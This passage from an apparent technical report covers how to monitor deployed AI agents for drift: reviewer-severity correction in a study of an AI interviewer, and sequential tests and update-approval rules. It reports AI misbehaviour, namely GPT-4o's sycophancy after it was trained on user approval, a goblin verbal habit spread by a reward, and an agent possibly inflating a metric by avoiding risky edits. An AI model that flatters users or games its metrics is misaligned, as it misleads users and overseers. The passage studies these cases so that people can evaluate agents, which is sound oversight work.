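In each case, the results of the two controls should stay level. The agent is over-policing psychology only if false alarms rise there without a similar rise in biology and economics. If they rise similarly in all three fields, the agent has become harsher in general. The share of flawed papers is the same in every field, so nothing in the agent's work would justify treating psychologists more harshly.

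If the agent has grown lax rather than lost skill, it should also wrongly report the frequent flaw less often in sound papers. To check this, researchers need to record its reasons for objecting. Comparing the two groups of copies shows whether exposure caused the change. If only the copies that often encountered unreported hypotheses stop objecting to them, while the other copies still object when tested on the same papers, the difference comes from what the copies encountered in their work and not from how hard the flaw is to detect.

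The same study could test whether early chance events make an agent harsh towards one field. In the first month, two copies in each group would receive most of their flawed psychology papers, and the other two would receive most of their flawed biology papers. The totals for the year would stay equal. If the copies were still harsher towards the field that looked worse early on, the early imbalance would have had a lasting effect.

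Planted flaws may differ from those authors make, and Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. The researchers should therefore add some manuscripts with real flaws that specialists have already identified, and report those results separately.

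## Records of deployed systems, and judges who change too

Researchers studying the screening agent can give every frozen copy the same papers and mark its verdicts against a fixed answer key. Companies with deployed agents increasingly use a simpler method, in which people score a sample of the agent's recent work every few weeks. The cases differ each time, and the scorers may too. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, measured how much the scorers affected the results for one such agent, which interviews job applicants by voice and video.

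Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews, in 14 batches from late March to late August 2026. Their form had a checklist for each of nine areas, including latency (how long the agent takes to reply), audio quality and the structure of the conversation. The average over the nine areas is an index of the interview's technical quality. Reviewers also noted any critical failure, a fault they considered a deal-breaker, and gave an overall impression from 1 to 10.

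### Separating the agent from its reviewers

The study treats each score as a sum of three parts:

y = θ_t + γ_r + ε

Here y is the score that reviewer r gives an interview from batch t, and θ_t is the agent's quality in that batch. The term γ_r represents the reviewer's severity, with lower values for stricter reviewers, and ε is noise from sources such as an unusually awkward applicant.

The same problem would arise if people rated the screening agent's reports out of 100. In this invented example, reviewer B replaces reviewer A after May.

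| Reports from | A's average rating | B's average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 80 | none |
| May | 84 | 70 |
| August | none | 75 |

The reports improved by 9 points from March to August, even though the ratings fell from 80 to 75. Both reviewers rated reports from May, and B's ratings were 14 points lower, so B is stricter. A's ratings rose by 4 points from March to May, and B's rose by 5 from May to August. Without the overlap in May, the publisher couldn't tell whether the agent had improved or had lost 5 points under two equally strict reviewers.

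The method measures only differences between reviewers, so it doesn't show whether A is too lenient or B too strict. It also works only if both reviewers got reports of similar quality in May, because a reviewer who gets the worst ones will look strict.

In the interviewer study, reviewer A scored recordings in all 14 batches. Reviewer B joined in May and shared nine batches with A, and a third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Within the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The overlap cost little, because the two reviewers could score different recordings from the same batch. The firm paid its reviewers about $7,800 a month in total.

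### An improvement hidden by a new reviewer

The raw average of the index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but by 0.102 after adjustment for the reviewers. The trends differ because B took on about half of the work from late May, as the agent was improving.

For example, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 between the 9 May and 10 August batches. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) on 10 August, which lowered that batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79, or about 0.34. The raw average therefore rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded).

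Zhang and Esposito also calculated the trend from A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, and found a rise of 0.124 a month. This is good evidence that the correction didn't create the improvement. Over the whole period, their smoothed estimate of the agent's quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.07.

The correction is less reliable for a single batch, because the gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more variation than chance would easily explain. In the batch of 1 June, the gap was 0.53 and B scored about half of the recordings. Correcting B's scores by 0.79 therefore puts that batch's average about 0.13 above A's own average for it. A publisher deciding whether to restore an old memory after one bad month would need to allow for errors of this size.

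Critical failures followed a different course from the index. Their estimated rate rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August. Engineers released a new version on 12 April. In the two batches after that release, the index was 0.20 standard deviations higher than in the two before, but the critical-failure rate was also 4.7 percentage points higher. Someone who compared only March with August would have missed the rise.

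The firm's summary showed a critical-failure rate of zero for the last batch, which had only 35 recordings. If the true rate was still 2.5%, a batch that small would have no failures about 41% of the time.

### Why one correction would not fit every item

Reviewer B was stricter than A on the index but more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings compared with A's 5.0%. Some of that difference is because A also scored the spring batches, when failures were more common, but B's rate was still 2.2 points lower within the same batches. B's arrival therefore made the improvement in the index look smaller and the fall in critical failures look larger. The raw critical failure rate fell by 1.16 points a month. The adjusted rate fell by 0.78 points a month, which could be due to chance.

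The gap also varied between areas of the form. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would make structure 0.66 too high and leave latency 0.61 too low. Because B joined partway through, structure would then appear to improve from late May.

Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers differ most when an item asks for a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Reviewers agree more on whether an event happened, such as the video freezing. Near-perfect scores could explain some of the agreement, but not all of it. Full marks went to 99% of recordings for freezes but only 67% for conversation structure, where the reviewers still nearly agreed.

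For the screening agent, "the authors tested twenty hypotheses and reported one" is closer to an event that either happened or didn't, while "the sample is too small" is a matter of degree. If a stricter psychologist took over checking the agent's small-sample flags, more of them might count as correct even though the agent hadn't changed. A more lenient replacement could make the agent look as if it had begun to flag too many psychology papers. The publisher would need to have reviewers in each field check some of the same flags, and to correct for differences between reviewers separately for each type of flaw.

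A detailed form can also leave out something important. The average overall impression score for an unreleased test version of the firm's interviewer fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 between spring and early summer, while scores in the nine checklist areas hardly changed. One reviewer gave almost all of these scores, so a change in that person's standard could have contributed. But engineers were also experimenting with how the test version reconnected dropped calls, and the reviewer may have noticed something the checklists didn't cover. The drop in the impression score gave the firm a reason to look more closely.

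### What else changed between March and August

Much of the improvement probably came from engineers' changes rather than from anything the interviewer learned by doing interviews. In the April release, engineers rewrote the component that selects the agent's voice output and removed several hundred lines of instructions. In a late July release, they added a way to track questions. Over the period, the share of recordings that lost marks for conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%. This was the only area whose improvement remained statistically significant after the Holm correction. Areas that no recorded engineering work addressed did not change.

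The engineers' records don't explain the largest single jump in the adjusted index, which came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release. Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations: someone changed a setting outside the recorded code, the supplier of the underlying model updated it without changing its name, or different people were applying for jobs. A publisher that tested its agent only after official updates would miss such a change.

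The applicants did change, with software and engineering jobs rising from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings contain no information about the job or the applicant, so the researchers could not compare similar interviews across the months. Some critical failures may also have been faults in the recordings. When an applicant reconnected during an interview, a new recording could overwrite the first one, and a reviewer might score the loss as a failure of the agent.

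The reviewers could also have become more lenient together. If the agent's quality falls by k while every reviewer's scores rise by k, the total stays the same:

(θ_t − k) + (γ_r + k) = θ_t + γ_r

Overlap between reviewers can't reveal this, because the gap between them doesn't change. Zhang and Esposito assume it didn't happen. The firm could test the assumption by adding some of March's recordings, with the dates removed, to a later batch. The agent's performance in those recordings is fixed, so any systematic change in their scores would come from the reviewers. A similar check could have helped show whether the code reviewers on GitHub had become habituated.

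Support tickets give some evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Between 5 May and 17 September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues from the same group of users. Relative to the estimated number of interviews, they fell by about 7% a month. These declines agree with the direction of the change in the index but don't confirm its size. The number of interview tickets grew, but more slowly than the number of interviews. Tickets per interview rose in June and July before falling. The firm had no consistent ticket record before May, so tickets can't show whether critical failures really rose in April.

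Tech Policy Press' contributor profile *Mark Esposito* and platform.coop's page of the same title both list Esposito as chief economist of micro1. The company sells an AI interviewer called Zara and is probably the firm in the study. It also publishes a testimonial for Zara under the name Dr. Mark Esposito.

This matters because the adjustment turned a flat result into a favourable one. In the study's favour, A's unadjusted scores show the same improvement, and the paper reports the rise in critical failures after the April release. It also does not attribute the agent's improvement to the evaluation programme, because the firm left no part of its service unevaluated for comparison. Independent researchers would still need the individual scores to check the results.

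### Human examiners and model judges

Exam researchers have been dealing for much longer with reviewers whose judgment changes. Zhang and Esposito draw on this work, including Congdon and McQueen's *The stability of rater severity in large-scale assessment programs* (2000). Myford and Wolfe's *Monitoring rater performance over time* (2009) sets out a framework for detecting changes in examiners' accuracy and in how they use a scoring scale. Leckie and Baird's *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011) examines changes in severity as well as central tendency, the habit of giving scores near the middle.

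These faults need different corrections. If a reviewer who used to rate the screening agent's reports from 20 to 90 now uses only 40 to 70, a real improvement of 10 points might appear as about 4, and adding a constant to the ratings wouldn't restore the other 6. A reviewer who has become careless may give the same average rating as before but no longer separate good reports from bad ones. To detect this, the publisher needs some reports whose quality it already knows.

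For items with only two outcomes, exam researchers can use the many-facet Rasch model, the subject of a 1989 book by Linacre that Zhang and Esposito cite. In its simplest form:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − severity

P is the chance that the reviewer passes the item, and a stricter reviewer has a higher severity. Raising severity by one unit lowers a 50% pass rate by 23 points, to 27%, but lowers a 90% pass rate by only 13 points, to 77%. The same change in a reviewer can therefore lower an agent's pass rate more on harder items than on easier ones. If the publisher's agent had high pass rates in biology and moderate ones in psychology, a stricter reviewer would make it appear to decline mainly in psychology.

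A language model that scores an agent's work also has its own severity. Zhang and Esposito cite *Rating the raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) and *Accounting for bias enables sustainable LLM evaluation* (Katoch and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of this. They treat each new version of a model judge as a new reviewer. Guo found Claude Opus 5.5 far stricter than Opus 4.6, so a publisher that switched judges from one to the other could see a large, immediate change in its scores, regardless of any change in the screening agent.

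A change of model judge is easier to correct for than a change of human judge. A publisher that has kept all of the agent's reports can have the new version of the judge rescore them, so that every score in the series comes from one judge. If that costs too much, the old and new versions can both score the same few hundred reports, and the publisher can estimate how much their scores differ for each field and type of flaw.

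Neither method helps if the supplier changes the model without changing its name. To detect such a change, the publisher could keep a fixed set of old reports and have the judge score them again every month. The judge should have no memory of its earlier scores, or it may repeat them. If the scores for the old reports change by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

Old reports may stop being a good check on the judge as the agent's writing changes. The judge in the email study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues raised more false alarms about replies written with memory, so its severity depended partly on the text it scored. A publisher that checked its judge only on reports from January, when the agent's memory was nearly empty, could miss an error like this. The publisher could add newer reports every few months and have specialists check a random sample of the judge's scores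 on them.

### Users' approval as a reward for GPT-4o

People's judgements can also change the agent itself if developers use them for training. Several developers have described how this went wrong in their own products. In these cases, the developers chose the rewards, trained new versions and decided when to release them. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't define such updates as continual learning, because the system isn't adapting by itself. The accounts therefore can't show how often persistent agents drift, but they are relevant because they show what can happen when a model learns from feedback, and agents that store users' reactions in memory learn from similar feedback.

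On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training.

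OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main reward still favours honesty.

| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total without user approval | Total if approval counts for 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

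Training on the main reward alone would make the honest answer more likely, but once approval counts for 30%, training would favour the flattering one. This can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose, even if each reward looks sensible on its own.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Results from its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because of the positive results from users.

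An A/B test has the advantage of running both versions over the same period, so a change in what people ask affects both. In this case, though, the test was a poor check on the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. The update had trained the model on thumbs ratings, so anything that won approval without being useful could raise both the reward and the test result. The expert testers were a more independent source, and their vague unease proved more informative than the favourable numbers, much as the interviewer's overall impression score reflected something that its checklists missed.

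OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend and changed the model's instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback.

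The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from those ratings. It also reported that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

The publisher could easily make the same mistake. Authors would probably give better ratings to an agent that passes their papers. If the agent learned from those ratings, it would tend to become more lenient, and authors would then say in a survey that they were happier with it. The publisher could test the agent separately by having specialists check its verdicts without knowing how authors rated them.

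### How the goblins spread

Feedback can also teach a model a habit that nobody intended to reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked for both words to be included in the search. In ChatGPT, the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

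Mentions of the creatures rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with those words. Differences in subject matter can't explain this, because the tasks were the same. But these answers may also have differed in other ways, such as being more playful in general.

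OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. As training went on, however, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. It also describes how the habit could reinforce itself:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
2. The model then mentions goblins more often.
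3. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
4. The next round of training makes the habit stronger.

OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which supports the third step. It didn't report an experiment that removed those examples and changed nothing else, so the strength of the loop remains unknown. Persistent agents can have a shorter loop, because they can retrieve their old answers without a developer putting them into a training set.

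OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. The fall alone doesn't show that the model had lost the habit, because mentions would have dropped by about two-thirds if the same model had given ordinary responses in place of all the Nerdy ones. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming product, to suppress the mentions.

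Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this case as an example of a change in one tendency spreading to another. The screening agent might develop a similar problem if it were rewarded for thorough reviews of statistical papers. If reviewers took "the sample may be too small" as a sign of thoroughness, the agent could learn to write it more often, then carry the habit into reviews of qualitative psychology. This would do more harm than mentioning a goblin, because the phrase could affect the verdict.

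Most accuracy tests would not check for a verbal habit. A publisher could count phrases in the agent's reports each month, separately for each field, and investigate large changes. Specialists would still have to check whether the agent's criticism was correct, since more papers may really have small samples. OpenAI had to make a similar distinction when it looked for other creatures. It found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

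### Training on live use

Cursor has gone furthest in making users' reactions a regular part of training. It used this approach for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, before applying it to Composer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes learning from which suggestions users accept and reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Composer's frequent updates make it harder to distinguish from an agent that changes through use, but Cursor still chooses the reward and decides which versions to release.

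Cursor trains on real use because it finds users much harder to simulate than computers. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version on reactions to that version. Reactions to earlier versions would make training harder and increase the risk of strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped being useful. Reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch. A single publisher would have far fewer reactions, so a handful of corrections could push its agent in the wrong direction.

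In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. What users do with an edit is probably better evidence than whether they give it a thumbs-up, since flattery doesn't make code work. But these are the company's own figures, without margins of error, and they don't show whether the code was correct, since a user may keep an edit without noticing a fault in it.

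The first measure can also improve just because the agent attempts fewer risky edits. Imagine that an agent makes 100 edits, 60 safe and 40 risky, and that users keep 90% of the safe ones and 50% of the risky ones, or 74 in total. If the agent stops attempting half of the risky edits, users keep 64 of 80, or 80%. The score rises by six points, but users get ten fewer edits they want to keep. Composer's earlier habit of putting off risky edits could have this effect, though nothing in Cursor's account suggests that it produced the A/B result. Cursor therefore also needs to track how often the model edits at all.

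Jackson and colleagues argue that models find it harder to get away with such tricks in real use than in simulations, because users trying to get work done will object. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters, since users in its A/B test seemed to like a version that OpenAI withdrew days later.

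Programmers also have an unusually good chance to object to bad edits. They usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, and code that doesn't run is hard to ignore. The screening agent rarely gets such feedback on the flawed papers it passes.

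## Deciding over time whether a change is real

A publisher that tests a frozen copy of its screening agent every month has to decide after each test whether to keep the latest memory, investigate, or restore an older copy. Some months will look bad by chance, so the publisher needs a rule for how much evidence each decision requires, and it should write the rule before seeing any results.

### False alarms from repeated tests

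Suppose the publisher tests for a change at the 5% level, so an agent that hasn't changed still has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent stays the same all year, the chance that at least one of twelve independent monthly tests gives a false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

With ten fields there are 120 tests a year. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 99.8%, and the publisher should expect about six a year. If it restored an older memory after each one, it would needlessly throw away useful lessons.

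Dividing the 5% by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. But each test then has to use a significance level of about 0.04%, so the publisher needs more papers or will miss more real changes.

Monthly tests are often not independent. If the publisher compares every month with the same release test, and the agent happened to do unusually well on it, every later month will look worse. The release test should therefore be larger than the monthly ones.

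### How many papers a test needs

Let p₁ be the share of sound papers the agent wrongly flags at the first date, p₂ the share at the second, and p̄ their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real change 80% of the time, the number of sound papers needed at each date is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Sound papers flagged at release | Sound papers flagged later | Sound papers needed at each date |
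| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 36% | 123 |
| 20% | 28% | 447 |
| 20% | 24% | 1,683 |

With only 50 sound papers, the publisher would detect a rise in the agent's false flags from 20% to 36% about 43% of the time. Detecting that rise more reliably would take about 123 sound papers, or about 300 if the publisher divided the 5% significance level among 120 tests. Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of papers needed. These figures cover one field, and the publisher also needs flawed papers to find out whether the agent has grown lax. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of papers with a particular flaw that the agent catches takes about 93 such papers at each date.

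Using the same papers at both dates makes the test more precise, because differences in difficulty between papers cancel out. Suppose that out of every 100 sound papers, the agent newly flags 18 and stops flagging 2. That is also a rise of 16 points, but the publisher can detect it with about 59 papers.

### Keep, investigate or roll back

A test that finds no significant change doesn't show that the agent is unchanged. With a different set of 123 sound papers at each date and a false-flag rate near 20%, the measured change in that rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. A publisher that kept every update for which the test found no significant change could easily keep one that raised the false-flag rate by 8 points.

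A safer approach is to set the largest acceptable rise in advance and compare the whole confidence interval with that limit. If the limit is 5 points, the publisher can keep the update when the whole interval is below 5 and roll it back when the whole interval is above 5. If the interval includes 5, the publisher should investigate and test more papers.

If each test uses different papers, it takes about 1,000 sound papers per test to show that an equally good update is less than 5 points worse. Reusing the same papers lowers this to about 126 if the update changes only four verdicts in 100, two in each direction. An update that changes few verdicts therefore needs far fewer papers for approval when the tests reuse them.

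An investigation would start with the controls from the earlier experiments. If the model without memory also flags sound papers more often, restoring an old memory won't help. If only the copies with memory have changed, the publisher can remove the month's new psychology notes and test again, which may preserve what the agent learned about biology. If the agent rejects papers on its own, it makes sense to send its rejections to an editor during the investigation.

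### Adding up small changes

Several slightly bad months in a row can be stronger evidence than one very bad month, but separate monthly tests ignore this. A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up the evidence:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the result in month t, and S starts at zero. The allowance k is usually halfway between the normal result and the result the publisher wants to detect. Good months lower S, but never below zero. The publisher sets a limit in advance and investigates when S passes it.

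In this invented run, the agent normally flags 20% of sound psychology papers, and the publisher wants to detect a rise to 28%. It tests 100 sound papers a month, with k = 24 and a limit of 10.

| Month | Sound papers flagged, x (%) | x − k | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 22 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 27 | 3 | 8 |
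| 8 | 27 | 3 | 11 |

S passes the limit in month eight. Testing each month separately at the 5% level would not have flagged any of them, because an unchanged agent can reach up to about 28% by chance.

If the papers are new each month, these settings give a false alarm roughly once in 40 years for one field, or once in four years across ten fields. Detecting a real rise to 28% takes a little over three months on average. But the chart depends on knowing the normal rate. If the true rate at release was 24% but a lucky test showed 20%, the publisher would get a false alarm after about a year on average.

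A second chart, tracking the share of flawed papers the agent misses, would show if the agent was becoming more lax. The publisher needs both charts to tell a shifted threshold from a change in skill.

### Checking as results arrive

A publisher that tests a few papers every day may want to check the running result each time. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way, because anyone who checks after every paper and stops at the first significant result will eventually find one, even if the agent hasn't changed.

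Statistical methods for detecting changes in data as they arrive date back at least to Wald's work in 1945, according to *WATCH* (2025). More recent methods remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results or why they stop. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two of them, *e-processes* for testing and *confidence sequences* for estimation.

An e-process resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The publisher could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.4 whenever the agent flags a sound paper, and multiply it by 0.9 whenever the agent passes one. These multipliers compare a false-flag rate of 28% with one of 20% (0.28/0.20 and 0.72/0.80). If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is:

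0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

The score then does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds even if the publisher checks the score after every paper for years. If the rate is really 28% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 170 sound papers on average. At 36%, it takes about 60 papers.

A confidence sequence is a running range for the false-flag rate, with at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every check. This guarantee makes the range wider on any one day than an ordinary confidence interval.

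A long good record can make the e-process slow to detect a change. After 500 sound papers at a rate of 20%, the score would typically be about 0.0002. If the rate then rose to 28%, the score would need more than 600 further papers to reach 20. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because S never falls below zero, but it is certain to give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for changes that begin partway through, and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in errors is larger.

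Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore shifts that leave a model's performance about the same. They therefore track the model's losses, which measure how bad its errors are, instead of looking for any change in its inputs. A publisher using this approach wouldn't investigate an agent merely because it had begun to write longer reports.

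The period averaged also affects how soon a change shows. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model's average loss since monitoring began. Suppose the agent flags 20% of sound papers for a year, then suddenly flags 36%. Its running average would take four months to reach 24%. An average over only recent months would show the change sooner but vary more by chance.

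These methods were designed for models that stay fixed while their inputs change. The same arithmetic works for an agent that changes, provided the publisher draws the test papers at random from a large collection. It fails if the publisher counts the same 100 papers as new evidence every month. If the agent wrongly flagged the same 25 of them each time, the evidence of a problem would seem to grow even though the agent had made no new errors. With a fixed set, the publisher should compare each verdict with the agent's verdict on that paper at release.

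### How often to test

Frequent tests cost money, while rare ones leave the publisher relying on old results. Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for balancing the two. It uses these quantities:

- h is the number of weeks between tests.
- c is the cost of one test.
- q is the drift rate, meaning the variance that unrecorded changes add to the agent's quality each week.
- P is the variance of the publisher's estimate just after a test.
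- κ (kappa) is the weekly cost of acting on a wrong estimate, per squared unit of error.

Uncertainty grows from P just after a test to P + qh just before the next one, so it averages P + qh/2. The average weekly cost is therefore:

c/h + κ(P + qh/2)

Longer intervals lower the first part and raise the second. If the test's own error is small compared with the drift between tests, P hardly depends on h, and the cheapest interval is:

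h = √(2c / (κq))

Suppose the share of sound psychology papers that the agent flags typically moves by 2 percentage points a week, in either direction. Then q is 2², or 4. A test costs $600, and κ is $3, so an estimate wrong by 5 points costs 5² × $3, or $75, a week. The best interval is √(1,200/12), or 10 weeks. At that interval the publisher spends $60 a week on tests and loses an average of $60 a week because its latest result is out of date. The total is $120 a week, and testing every 5 weeks or every 20 weeks would raise it to $150.

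The same quantities show how long a result stays useful. If D is the size of change the publisher cares about, the standard deviation of its uncertainty reaches D after this many weeks:

(D² − P) / q

If the test has a standard error of 3 points, P is 9. For a change of 8 points, the result goes stale after (64 − 9)/4, or about 14 weeks. By then the publisher's estimate has roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong by more than 8 points. To keep that chance to 5%, the publisher would have to test again after about two weeks.

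For the AI interviewer, Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change in the technical index that they saw around a release. They estimate that a result would go stale after about five weeks, but the 95% interval for the drift rate gives a range of one to 21 weeks. They estimated q from only 14 batches, and the index moved in a few steps instead of drifting steadily. Apart from the unexplained jump in late May and the changes at the three releases, the batches are consistent with no movement.

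So five weeks is a poor guide for other agents. The researchers didn't calculate a best interval even for this agent, because they didn't know what errors cost the firm. If an agent changes in steps, it makes sense to test after every known update, and also on a regular schedule to catch unknown ones. A formula that assumes steady drift would also have been a poor fit for the customer-service agent that suddenly became less safe after about 60 rounds.

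Testing has no value if the publisher would do the same thing whatever the result. Zhang and Esposito prove this in their model, and their case suggests it matters in practice. The firm received new findings about every two weeks but changed the interviewer only three times in five months, so faster repairs might have helped more than extra tests. But the firm may simply have preferred to combine many changes in each release.

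### Decline through approved updates

A series of approved updates can make an agent much worse even if every update passes its test. Suppose the publisher lets each monthly update raise the share of sound psychology papers that the agent flags by up to 2 percentage points over the previous version. That share could rise from 20% to 36% in eight months without breaking the rule.

Drug researchers often test whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is tested only against the last one, small losses can add up, a problem they call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for the same problem in software that diagnoses patients. They simulated several rules for approving new versions, each 50 times, with a margin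 of 5 percentage points for both the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each version. Each step was within the margin, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the share of sick patients detected by the last approved version. Results on the other measure were nearly the same.

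| A new version must pass a test against | Proposals steadily decline | Proposals rise, then alternately fall and rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing only with the last version led to a loss of about 7 points when the proposals got steadily worse. Comparing only with the original largely prevented that loss, but after the software had improved, a version much worse than its predecessor could still pass because the original was so weak.

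The screening agent could go wrong in the same two ways. If it learned to flag only 10% of sound psychology papers and then gradually rose back to 19%, a comparison with its 20% rate at release would still show an improvement.

Small losses are also hard to detect one at a time. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 sound papers at each date, while detecting the total rise from 20% to 36% takes only 123. The publisher should therefore keep frozen copies of the release version and the best version so far, and compare each update with both, field by field. If a field's rules have changed, the publisher should rerun the frozen copies and score them against the current answer key.

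The strictest rule in the table compares each proposal with every approved version, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new proposal uses part of that allowance, which becomes available again as old tests leave the window. With an unlimited window, the allowance would eventually run out and the software could hardly change.

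This caution is a drawback when the proposed updates are good. When every proposal was 4 points better on both measures, the software detected an average of 75.3% of sick patients over the run under the strict rule, compared with 77.1% under the rule that checked only the last version and 79.0% when every proposal was approved. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

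The guarantee also assumes that better versions stay better. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, the strict rule scored 63.3% at the end, while the original version scored 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, because earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same.

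### What US medical-device rules ask for

Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until then, the agency had approved only "locked" algorithms, and significant changes to them needed a new review. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

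FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers AI devices that engineers update by hand and ones that update automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes and how the device should perform after them.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with criteria for acceptance that the manufacturer sets in advance.
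3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The test data should be independent of the data used to build and tune the model, and should generally come from different sites. They should also represent the patients who will use the device, including groups defined by age, sex, race and severity of illness, so a good average result is not enough. Releasing a change that misses its acceptance criteria departs from the plan, and the manufacturer will probably need a new application.

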